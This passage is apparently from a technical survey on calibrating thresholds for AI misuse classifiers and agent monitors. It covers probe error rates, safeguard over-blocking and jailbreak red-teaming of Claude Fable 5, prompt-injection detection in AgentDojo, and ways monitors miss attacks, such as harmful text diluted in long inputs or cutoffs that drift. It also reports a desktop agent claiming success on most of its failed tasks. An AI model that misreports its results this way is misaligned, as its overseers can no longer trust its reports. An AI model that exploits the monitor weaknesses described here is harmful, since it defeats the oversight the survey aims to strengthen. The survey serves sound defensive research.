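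| Test data | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False positives** | | | | |
| Ordinary programming requests | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Hard negatives, short | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Hard negatives, several turns | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Ordinary long inputs | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | |
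| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Long inputs | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red-teaming | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probes performed worst on long inputs. The ordinary long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and none of the three probes had trained on anything similar. The linear probe averages its score over the whole input, so a short harmful passage has little effect on the result. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but both probes still missed nearly every long attack. Both also had very few false positives on long inputs, so an operator who watched only the flag rate would not have noticed the problem.

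Using the highest score anywhere in the input can flag too many harmless inputs. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long inputs, presumably because an input with more tokens has more chances to produce one high score. As a compromise, the selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Training an attention probe directly on long inputs also worked, but was 22 times as expensive.

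Some of the smaller differences in the table mean little. The rates for hard negatives over several turns are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests a test set of 61 conversations, so 11.5% and 8.2% would be seven conversations and five. The differences in missed attacks are harder to dismiss. The selected probe missed a quarter of the attacks that unfolded over several turns and more than 40% of those from automated red-teaming, at a cutoff that flagged 0.7% of ordinary programming requests. On a service with 10 million such requests a day, that would be about 70,000 false alarms. The 0.7% rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because production traffic is more varied and programming requests are probably among the harder ones for a cyberattack filter.

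### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger model

Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with a prompted language model, using two cutoffs. If the probe's score is at or below t₀, the request passes. If the score is at or above t₁, the system treats the request as an attack. Only requests with scores between the two cutoffs go to the language model, whose answer is final.

The simplest way to set the two cutoffs is to start from the probe's ordinary cutoff t and defer every request that scores between t − δ and t + δ. A wider band costs more because it defers more requests. Kramár and colleagues preferred to try all pairs of cutoffs and keep those with the lowest error at each level of cost, since the best band may not be symmetrical around t.

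The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Deferring about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, and the combination could beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. Widening the band of probe scores deferred to Flash made the results worse beyond a certain point, because Flash overruled the probe on cases the probe had got right. The error bars overlapped for most combinations, so these results support the general approach more than any particular band.

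Unlike the probe in Anthropic's cascade, Google's probe can block a request on its own. When attacks are rare, few requests score above the upper cutoff, so the cutoff saves very little computation. It mainly prevents the language model from clearing those requests. If a harmless request scores that high, the probe blocks it without a second check.

### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block far more requests than a target of 0.1% would allow. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's cybersecurity safeguards have the same two-stage design as the production system above, and the company put robustness and coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch sooner. It did this by making the safety margin, the band of probably benign requests that its classifiers block, much larger than for any earlier model.

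The margin also provides some protection against jailbreaks. A technique that lowers a request's score only slightly will let through requests in the margin, most of which are harmless. More dangerous requests score further above the cutoff, so an attacker needs a stronger technique to get them through.

A later post by Anthropic shows what the margin contains. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

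- Prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, which they should also block until Anthropic has better ways to recognise legitimate professionals.
- Low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic would like to allow many of these requests but still blocks "a large fraction" of them.
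- Benign use, such as debugging, which the classifiers should allow.

Anthropic launched the model on 9 June 2026. Requests that triggered the cybersecurity, biology and chemistry classifiers went to the less capable Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it puts an upper bound on the total disruption but doesn't measure the false-positive rate. The figure is also per session, so it is hard to compare with refusal rates per request. If every session had 20 requests and the blocks occurred at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

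Complaints began within days. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reported that examples of the filters triggering were spreading online and that the filters seemed "quite sensitive". A separate safeguard, against helping to develop rival frontier models, was initially invisible to users. Anthropic soon made it visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

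*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, used 120 questions from MMLU, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

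The overall block rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects and is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary traffic. The difference between subjects is too large to be explained by the small samples. All 15 high-school biology questions were blocked, including one about natural selection in giraffes. If the true block rate for that subject were below 82%, the chance of this result would be less than 5%.

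These blocks count as false positives in the sense used here, because the questions were harmless. But Anthropic had intended to reroute most biology requests, so the classifier was largely doing what its developer wanted. Retuning it to match that policy more closely would not have helped the students.

*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that rerouting also prevented several independent organisations from fully testing the model, because some answers came from the fallback model instead. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

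On 12 June the US government applied export controls to the model because of the bypass that Amazon researchers had found, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic found in its tests that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it judged the behaviour exposed by the bypass to be routine defensive work, within the safety margin. It still trained the stricter classifier described earlier, which flags more harmless coding requests, and announced it on 30 June, when the government lifted the controls.

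The fix was questionable if judged only by the direct harm of the requests it blocks, because the technique offered attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere and the fix burdened ordinary programmers. But Anthropic had lost access to its own market for nearly three weeks over a low-severity miss. A developer that expects such consequences will set a stricter cutoff than it would if it considered only the estimated harm to victims.

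On 7 August Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Raising the old classifier's cutoff would also have reduced fallbacks, but it would have let more harmful requests through. Retraining can improve how the classifier ranks requests, so that questions about lab results score lower while dangerous ones still score high. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to fall back.

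The September release of Fable 5.1 brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says Claude Code users will see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Elsewhere it describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the reduction came from a new policy that allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities, which permitted some requests that had been correctly blocked under the old rules. The announcement also describes the 85% reduction for biology as a reduction in blocks on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine, whereas the August post applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks.

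Anthropic says in the system card for Fable 5.1 that it chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable, and that the safeguards still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. However, they were more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

The current help page, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, still tells users to expect high fallback rates on routine cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and model-development classifiers block before any output, and says these categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. It does not charge for requests blocked at that stage in other categories. The page doesn't list the rates, but under this policy Anthropic, rather than the user, bears part of the cost of a false alarm in the categories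 where false alarms are more common.

### What developers disclosed about missed harm

Anthropic's announcements give percentages for the reduction in blocks but not for the harm that might now get through. On biology, Anthropic says only, in the August post, that it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. Suppose the old classifier had produced 10,000 fallbacks, 100 of them for harmful requests, and the new one produces 1,500. The reduction is 85% whether those 1,500 include 95 of the harmful requests or only 60.

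There is more evidence for cybersecurity. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, where a model tries to turn known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%). The attempts aren't independent, because the model attempted the same 41 vulnerabilities repeatedly. The flags came after an average of 27 turns, out of a maximum of 300. According to the launch announcement, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on the company's cyber evaluations, none of which involved attempts to evade the safeguards.

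People who tried to evade the classifiers had mixed results. In over 1,000 hours, an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across most harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to finish one.

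Red-teaming of this kind measures how much work an attacker has to do. It doesn't give a detection rate, and the counts are often too small to rank one system above another. Cunningham and colleagues report these numbers of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of the target questions:

| System | Vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries |
|---|---|---|
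| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 |

The production system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities found per query, but the difference could be due to chance. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, testers would have found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about half the time. At the last-generation system's rate, they would have done so about 12% of the time. The bounty rules and target questions also changed between some of the tests.

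Testing a classifier on recorded attacks comes closer to measuring how it would perform at the cutoff used in deployment. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. The best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed when its cutoff was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. They warn that their method may underestimate the attack success rate. Recorded attacks also can't adapt to a new classifier as a determined person would.

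Kramár and colleagues went further by publishing both false positives and missed attacks at the same cutoff for each kind of test data, including the data on which their probes did badly. Anthropic published no comparable pair of figures with the changes to Fable 5's biology safeguards. To estimate how much real misuse a deployed classifier misses, a developer would have to look for harmful requests among those it let through, and these are so rare that a random sample would contain very few. Anthropic keeps traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days in most cases, partly to detect new attacks and identify false positives, so it has at least some of the data it would need for a more targeted search.

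## Setting alarm levels for monitors of long tasks

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and a monitor that scores every step can raise a false alarm at each one. A false-positive rate that looks low for one step can therefore lead to interruptions in a large share of harmless tasks. To prevent this, the operator has to decide what counts as one false alarm, then calibrate the cutoff on whole tasks.

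### How false alarms add up

Suppose each step of a harmless task has probability p of scoring above the alarm level. If the steps are independent, all n of them stay below it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| False-positive rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
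| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

If a monitor has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless step, and these errors are independent, about 40% of harmless ten-step tasks will trigger at least one alarm. To keep the share of harmless tasks that trigger an alarm to 5%, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.5% per step.

Steps in the same task are rarely independent. For example, an agent that tests a company's network for weaknesses may look suspicious from start to finish. Gao notes that if each of n steps has a false-alarm probability of p, and the steps are not independent, the probability of at least one false alarm can be anything from p to np (capped at 1). Suppose a monitor flags 5% of the steps in 1,000 harmless tasks of 20 steps each, or 1,000 steps in total. The operator would interrupt 5% of the tasks if the flagged steps all came from the same 50 tasks, but every task if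 each contained one flagged step. More data on single steps would not distinguish between these cases.

### Choosing the alarm unit

The alarm unit is whatever a single false alarm interrupts or sends to review. If an alarm stops the agent, the unit is the task. If a reviewer opens one ticket per conversation, however many messages the monitor flags, the unit is the conversation. The operator has to choose the unit before setting a cutoff because the same cutoff has a different false-positive rate for each unit. Retries complicate the choice because an agent that fails may start again, so one task can include several runs.

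Detection rates also accumulate over the steps of a task. A monitor that catches 20% of harmful steps would catch 67% of tasks with five harmful steps, if the steps were independent. Reporting a per-step false-positive rate next to a per-task detection rate therefore makes a monitor look much better than it is.

Even when the units match, the published figures may not be what the operator needs. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that looks for signs that training a model on a narrow task is making it misbehave more broadly. It checks 13 saved versions of the model (checkpoints) in each training run. It missed only 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints, but it fired in time in only 20 of 24 dangerous runs. It also flagged 2.0% of safe checkpoints, or about five of 251, which could have come from anywhere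 between one and five runs. Some of these flags may even have been useful, because a flag shortly before a run turns dangerous counts as a false positive.

### Calibrating on the highest score per task

To calibrate with the task as the unit, the operator runs the finished monitor on a set of harmless tasks and keeps only the highest score from each. A task triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the cutoff, so the operator can use these scores as an ordinary calibration set with any of the methods described earlier.

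The steps within a task can depend on each other in any way, because the calculation treats each task as a single case. The tasks themselves must be independent of each other, or just exchangeable for the weaker guarantee that holds on average. The minimum of 59 cases for a 5% budget therefore means 59 harmless tasks, however many steps each task has.

The alternative is to divide the budget among the steps and give each step its own cutoff. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares the two approaches for image generators, which build a picture in steps. With 18 steps and a 5% budget, dividing the budget requires at least 359 calibration cases for every step to have a finite cutoff, while calibrating on the maximum requires 19. Both figures are for a guarantee that holds on average. Dividing the budget also tends to be too strict when neighbouring steps have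 similar scores, because it counts overlapping alarms more than once.

When a monitor flags any task whose highest step score passes a single cutoff, most false alarms fall on long tasks because they have more steps that could score high. The tasks used to set the cutoff therefore need the same mix of lengths as the tasks in deployment. If step scores are independent and every task becomes twice as long, a 5% false-positive rate per task rises to almost 10%.

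### One cutoff or a sequential test

Sequential tests are a more elaborate way to decide when to raise an alarm. They combine all the scores so far into a running measure of the evidence. Schirmer and colleagues compared these tests with a single cutoff on the raw score, set by risk control on whole sequences.

In the mathematics test, two models wrote step-by-step solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 90% right and Mistral-7B, an older open model, got 26%. Another model rated each step for correctness, and the monitor raised an alarm as soon as a rating fell below the cutoff. An alarm on a correct solution counted as a false alarm.

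The sequential method, e-valuator, trains a classifier for each step to estimate how many times more likely the ratings so far would be for a wrong solution than for a correct one. If that ratio were exact, raising an alarm when it reached 20 would limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, however long the solution. A second version calibrates the cutoff on the highest ratio that each correct solution reaches.

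The single cutoff and the second version of e-valuator both kept false alarms within budget for both models. The first version exceeded budgets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions, probably because it uses only an estimate of the ratio. It caught the most wrong solutions at small budgets, but partly because it exceeded those budgets. With the high-probability guarantee, the single cutoff caught about as many wrong solutions as the second version.

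The single cutoff also raised its alarms sooner, about halfway through the solution on average, while e-valuator took much longer. But each average includes only the wrong solutions that the monitor caught. A monitor that also catches solutions that go wrong near the end will look slower, which may explain part of the difference.

Results on harmful content were similar. When Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, rated conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming, the second version of e-valuator caught the most attacks, but no monitor caught 80% of them. On FineHarm, a set of single responses, the single cutoff caught nearly all the harmful ones when it used scores from a classifier trained to rate harm token by token. The single cutoff was faster in both tests.

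The quality of the score mattered more than the decision rule. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the ratings of Mistral's solutions with the model's own token probabilities, which required no extra computation, detection fell from over 90% to about 50% with false alarms capped at 30%. Unlike e-valuator, a single cutoff lets the operator cap missed alarms instead of false ones. In the mathematics test, strict caps on misses led to many false alarms, especially on Claude's solutions.

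### Four monitors with locked cutoffs

Gao tested whether probes that rank cases well also work as alarms. The audit covers four settings:

- Models Under Pressure, where the probe looks for messages about high-stakes situations.
- LASR, where it predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request.
- AgentDojo, where it predicts whether an agent that has read an attacker's instructions in a tool's output will carry them out.
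- ST-WebAgentBench, where it predicts whether an agent using business software in a browser will fail at its task.

In each setting, Gao computed cutoffs from the highest scores of harmless cases, with 95% confidence, and fixed them before applying them to the test data. The target was to detect at least 80% of positive cases at both a 5% and a 10% budget. The table shows the results for probes that used only the model's activations.

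| Setting | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | 5% budget: FPR | 5% budget: detection | 10% budget: FPR | 10% budget: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| AgentDojo, main probe | 100 | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, secondary probe | 100 | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
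| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | no cutoff | – | no cutoff | – |

In AgentDojo, alarms were counted by case, and the agent attempted each case ten times. An alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm, and one on any attempt that carried out the attack counted as a detection. The secondary probe had an AUROC of 0.922 for ranking single attempts, but at the cutoff for a 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack at least once. Bad luck can't explain much of this, because a probe that caught 8% of such cases on average would miss all 38 only about 4% of the time.

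Gao separates three reasons for these failures, and each calls for a different remedy.

Although the test runs alone contained 2,237 scored actions, ST-WebAgentBench had too few independent harmless tasks to set any cutoff, even with a better probe.

In LASR, harmful and harmless cases overlapped too much among the highest scores. Calibration data was plentiful and the false-positive rate stayed within budget, but the 5% cutoff would have caught only 74.8% of harmful cases even without the margin for sampling error. This monitor therefore needs a score that better separates harmful from harmless cases. In Models Under Pressure, the small calibration set probably also contributed to the missed cases. With 69 calibration cases, the 5% cutoff had to be set at the highest harmless score, which produced a false-positive rate of only 1%.

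In AgentDojo, the cutoff didn't transfer from the calibration cases to the test cases, and nothing in the calibration certificate indicated this. With a 10% budget for false positives, the main probe's rate was 18.7%. A monitor that used only the visible text and one that combined both sources each reached 20.0%. If the two sets of cases had come from the same distribution, the main probe would have done this badly only 0.17% of the time. This figure assumes the cases are independent, but some share a user task, so the true probability may be higher.

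The number of attempts in a case also affected the results. At the 5% setting, the text monitor caught 36% of harmful cases when Gao counted only the first attempt and 5% when all ten were counted. Gao set a new cutoff each time. But counting a different single attempt also gave 5%, so the samples are too small to show a clear trend. They do show that a monitor's result on one attempt does not reliably predict its performance on a system that retries.

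Adding activations to a text monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% in Models Under Pressure at the 5% setting, and from 61% to 72% in LASR, so Gao doesn't conclude that activation probes are useless. The AgentDojo test involved only one small model and one type of attack, and it had 38 harmful cases instead of the planned 40. The audit is stronger evidence that a monitor with a high AUROC can fail as an alarm than of how often this happens.

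### Cyber misuse

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that scores every token that Beam, a model from Reflection AI, reads or writes. Half of the test conversations were longer than about 19,000 tokens. If false alarms on different tokens were independent, limiting them to 5% of conversations of that length would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 370,000 per token. The researchers instead set the cutoffs using whole conversations. They started with separate cutoffs for users' requests and the model's output, then moved both together until the probe flagged at most 5% of 3,846 harmless conversations.

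| Test data | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations detected |
|---|---|---|
| All agent conversations in the main test | 5.4% | 94.1% |
| – synthetic | 2.5% | 97.8% |
| – from deployment | 6.9% | 92.5% |
| – from Handshake, a data vendor | 9.6% | 98.1% |
| – from Gray Swan, a red-teaming company | 19.3% | 89.8% |
| Ordinary coding sessions (SWE-chat) | 0.56% | – |

Overall, the false-positive rate was close to the target, but it varied widely between sources. The figure for Gray Swan is imprecise, since it appears to come from 11 false alarms in just 57 harmless conversations. The rate for ordinary coding is the most encouraging, because some of those sessions ran to a million tokens.

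False alarms in these results also tended to cluster in the same conversations instead of occurring independently. Alfano and colleagues divided each conversation into chunks, such as a single request or action. The probe flagged 0.80% of the chunks in harmless conversations, and the published rates imply about 13 chunks per conversation. If the chunks were independent, up to about 10% of harmless conversations would have a false alarm, but the actual rate was about half that.

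A monitor can detect a harmful conversation too late. The probe detected 94% of the 2,828 harmful conversations, but it had flagged only 66% by the end of the first harmful chunk. It raised its first alarm before that chunk in 279 conversations, during it in 1,586 and after it in 795, and it never flagged the other 168. Some of the early alarms may have been false, although many of the supposedly harmless chunks that the probe flagged in harmful conversations looked harmful when the researchers read them.

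The unit matters in training too. Similar probes trained on one label per conversation were slightly better at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones, but much worse at finding where the harm occurred. An operator who ends the conversation after an alarm might prefer them, but blocking a single action and letting the rest continue requires probes trained on labels for each chunk.

### Errors in long tasks

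A monitor can also look for honest mistakes. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent completed 290 of 361 tasks and claimed success at the end of 64 of its 71 failures. Their monitor rates each step by signs of trouble, such as unexpected changes on the screen or phrases like "going in circles". At each step, it adds the rating minus a fixed allowance to a running total that can't fall below zero, and it raises an alarm when the total reaches the cutoff. A single odd step therefore matters less than a long series of them. Kumar and colleagues calibrated the cutoff on whole successful runs.

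| False-alarm budget | Successful runs flagged | Failures caught | Median warning before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

In 200 repeated splits of the data, the false-positive rate on new runs exceeded the budget 2.0% to 6.5% of the time, close to the 5% the procedure allows.

The median warning gets shorter as the budget grows because the extra failures caught with a lower cutoff are caught late. This happens even though lowering the cutoff never delays an alarm. The same effect makes the delays in Schirmer and colleagues' comparison hard to interpret.

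At small budgets, a simple count of steps did nearly as well as the full monitor. With a 10% budget, the step count caught 34% of failures, compared with 41% for the full monitor on new runs. The full monitor mainly detects tasks that run long. It caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications but none on document or media-player tasks, where the agent usually finished quickly and confidently with a wrong result.

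The harm a false alarm does depends largely on what happens after it. Stopping the agent at every alarm, at a 10% false-positive rate, saved 27% of the steps but reduced the share of completed tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%. Handing flagged tasks to a stronger model, at a 20% false-positive rate, rescued 23 failures and spoiled 8 runs that would have succeeded, so the number of completed tasks rose from 290 to 305. An operator who hands tasks over can therefore set a much lower alarm level than one who stops them.

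### When an alarm changes later scores

Calibration on single steps can also fail because an alarm affects later scores. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports this problem in a monitor for industrial maintenance, where an AI agent decides when to service an engine using a prediction of its remaining life. An attacker could tamper with the sensors, so the monitor compares each prediction with the last few it accepted. Remaining life should never rise, and it should fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use. If a prediction departs too far from this pattern, the monitor sends the decision to a person.

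The researchers wanted the monitor to escalate at most 5% of an engine's readings when nobody was tampering. They tested it on 10,196 readings from 100 simulated jet engines, with cutoffs calibrated either on single readings or on each engine's whole history.

| Accepted predictions in the comparison | Escalated, calibrated per reading | Escalated, calibrated per engine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.0% | 3.4% |
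| 10 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The monitor compares each new reading only with predictions it has accepted, so after one false alarm it judges the next readings against outdated values and may reject them as well. Calibration on single readings missed these runs of false alarms because it treated every prediction as accepted. With five predictions in the comparison, one engine in ten lost at least a third of its readings. With 30, the comparison was stable enough to meet the target either way.

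To calibrate per engine, Arunkumar and colleagues ran the whole monitor on each engine's history, including the effects of the monitor's own rejections, and raised the cutoffs until the average share of escalated readings met the target. With a memory of five, this raised them by 40–44%. Higher cutoffs also make it easier for an attacker to avoid detection. In a simulation of engines that ran until they failed, calibrating per engine cut false alarms from 9.8% to 3.3%, but raised the share of healthy readings that a hidden attacker could turn into a needless repair from 7.6% to 12.3%.

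The 5% target here limits the average share of readings that trigger false alarms, so it allows several per engine. At a rate of 3.4%, an engine with about 100 readings would have three or four. To avoid false alarms entirely on most engines, an operator would have to calibrate on each engine's highest score. The operator could then ignore the monitor's effect on its own later scores, because the monitor rejects nothing before its first alarm. But the cutoff would be even higher, so more tampering would get through.

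## How far a fixed threshold misses when the data change

A cutoff set for a low FPR lies far out in the tail of the harmless scores, where a modest shift in scores can push several times as many harmless requests over it. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution. A cutoff with a 1% FPR is then 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If new harmless traffic scores half a standard deviation higher on average, the cutoff is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new mean, and 3.4% of harmless requests exceed it. The table shows the realised FPR after this and other changes.

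| Budget | Scores fall by half a standard deviation | Scores rise by half | Scores rise by one | Same mean, 25% wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 12.6% | 25.9% | 9.4% |
| 1% | 0.24% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 3.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.48% | 1.8% | 0.67% |

A rise of half a standard deviation multiplies the FPR by 2.5 at a 5% budget, by 3.4 at 1% and by 4.8 at 0.1%. Under a stricter budget, the FPR exceeds the budget by a larger factor but by fewer percentage points. The factor matters more to a review team, because an operator who hired reviewers for a flag rate of 0.1% would need almost five times as many.

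Detection can change even more abruptly when all attacks of one kind get similar scores. Suppose they average 2.45 on the same scale, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The 1% cutoff catches 89% of them. If their scores drop by 0.25, it catches 10%. AUROC falls only from 0.993 to 0.986, because the attacks still outscore nearly all harmless requests. The ROC curve is almost vertical near this cutoff, so a tiny change in the FPR goes with a large change in detection.

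### Ranking failures and threshold failures

A filter that does badly on new data may have a threshold failure or a ranking failure. In a threshold failure, harmful cases still tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the cutoff is in the wrong place, and moving it restores a useful operating point. In a ranking failure, the score no longer separates the two groups, so no cutoff works well. AUROC helps tell the two failures apart.

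*The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which tests probes on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, points out that a probe's score can rank nearly every pair correctly even when no single cutoff is useful across pairs. Suppose a harmful chemistry question scores 0.9 and its harmless counterpart 0.8, while a harmful question about fraud scores 0.4 and its counterpart 0.3. Both pairs are in the right order, but any cutoff that catches the fraud question also blocks the harmless chemistry question.

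### Updating the model under a probe

The clearest threshold failures come from an experiment that changed only the model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to flag harmful prompts from a model's activations and set each probe's cutoff for a 1% false positive rate. They then replaced the model with a later version and kept the prompts, probes and cutoffs the same.

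In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate (FPR) at least doubled or at least halved. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, although AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. In all 11, a 5% cutoff missed its target by a smaller factor than the 1% cutoff, as the normal curve predicts.

One of the 11 changed in the opposite direction. Between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the FPR fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value and detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC changed by only 0.004. Users of such a filter would have seen fewer false positives, so their complaints would not have revealed the drop in detection.

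Changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores explained most of the movement in the false positive rate. Shire and Kim shifted and stretched the old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation. The resulting change in the false positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90% of 63 comparisons, and in 77% of the 22 where the rate had clearly moved. The calculation uses scores from the updated model, so it can explain the change but not forecast it.

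The false positive rate changed by a factor of two or more in eight of the first nine comparisons, most of which involved turning a base model into a chat model. It changed that much in only three of the other nine, which mostly involved updates to models that already followed instructions. But the two groups also differed in their data and in how the probe read the prompt, so the study doesn't establish which updates are dangerous. It also doesn't show how often developers keep an old probe and cutoff when they update a model.

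### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues varied the traffic while keeping the model fixed. They tested five detectors on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representations with those of reference prompts, layer by layer. GradSafe makes a similar comparison using gradients. HiddenDetect checks the model's hidden states for signs of refusal. The other two are a linear probe and windowed perplexity, which measures only how unpredictable the text is.

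The researchers set each cutoff to give a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then applied the same cutoffs to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains messages from real chatbot users.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
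| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

The actual FPR exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 cases. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could produce rates of up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 were above that. If the scores were normally distributed, MTK's rates of 11.6% to 27.2% would correspond to shifts of about 0.45 to 1.04 standard deviations. With a threshold set for a 1% FPR, the same shifts would produce an FPR of roughly 3% to 10%.

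Part of the reason is that Dolly also supplied some of the harmless reference prompts for MTK and the linear probe. New Dolly prompts closely resembled those references and got low scores, which led to low cutoffs. That can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity uses no reference prompts and still exceeded the budget on every model. The small calibration set doesn't explain the gap, because calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave a lower FPR than the Dolly cutoff did.

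Calibrating the threshold on about 1,000 real user prompts brought the false positive rate back to around 5% or below in most cases. Detection also fell, because much of it had depended on accepting the extra false alarms. These results are for the linear probe, with detection averaged over twelve families of jailbreaks.

| Model | FPR, curated cutoff | Attacks detected | FPR, real-user cutoff | Attacks detected |
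|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 3.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 2.8% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | about 5% | 40.3% |

A developer who measured false alarms on Dolly and detection on the attacks would have reported 95.4% detection at a 5% false positive rate (FPR) for Llama-2. No cutoff gave that combination on real traffic. The drop thus came partly from the threshold, which recalibration fixed, and partly from a weakness in the score that did not show up on the curated prompts. At a stricter 1% FPR, no detector that used the model's internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although mean AUROC reached 0.962.

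Averages over the families hide sudden jumps like the one described earlier, where MTK on Llama-2 went from catching 11% of the SAA family to all of it as the FPR rose by about two percentage points. When a cutoff is set for a 5% FPR using 200 prompts, the resulting FPR has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Whether the detector caught a tenth of these attacks or nearly all of them could therefore depend on which prompts were in the calibration sample. On Llama-3, MTK missed almost all SAA attacks, and small differences in the sample would not have helped.

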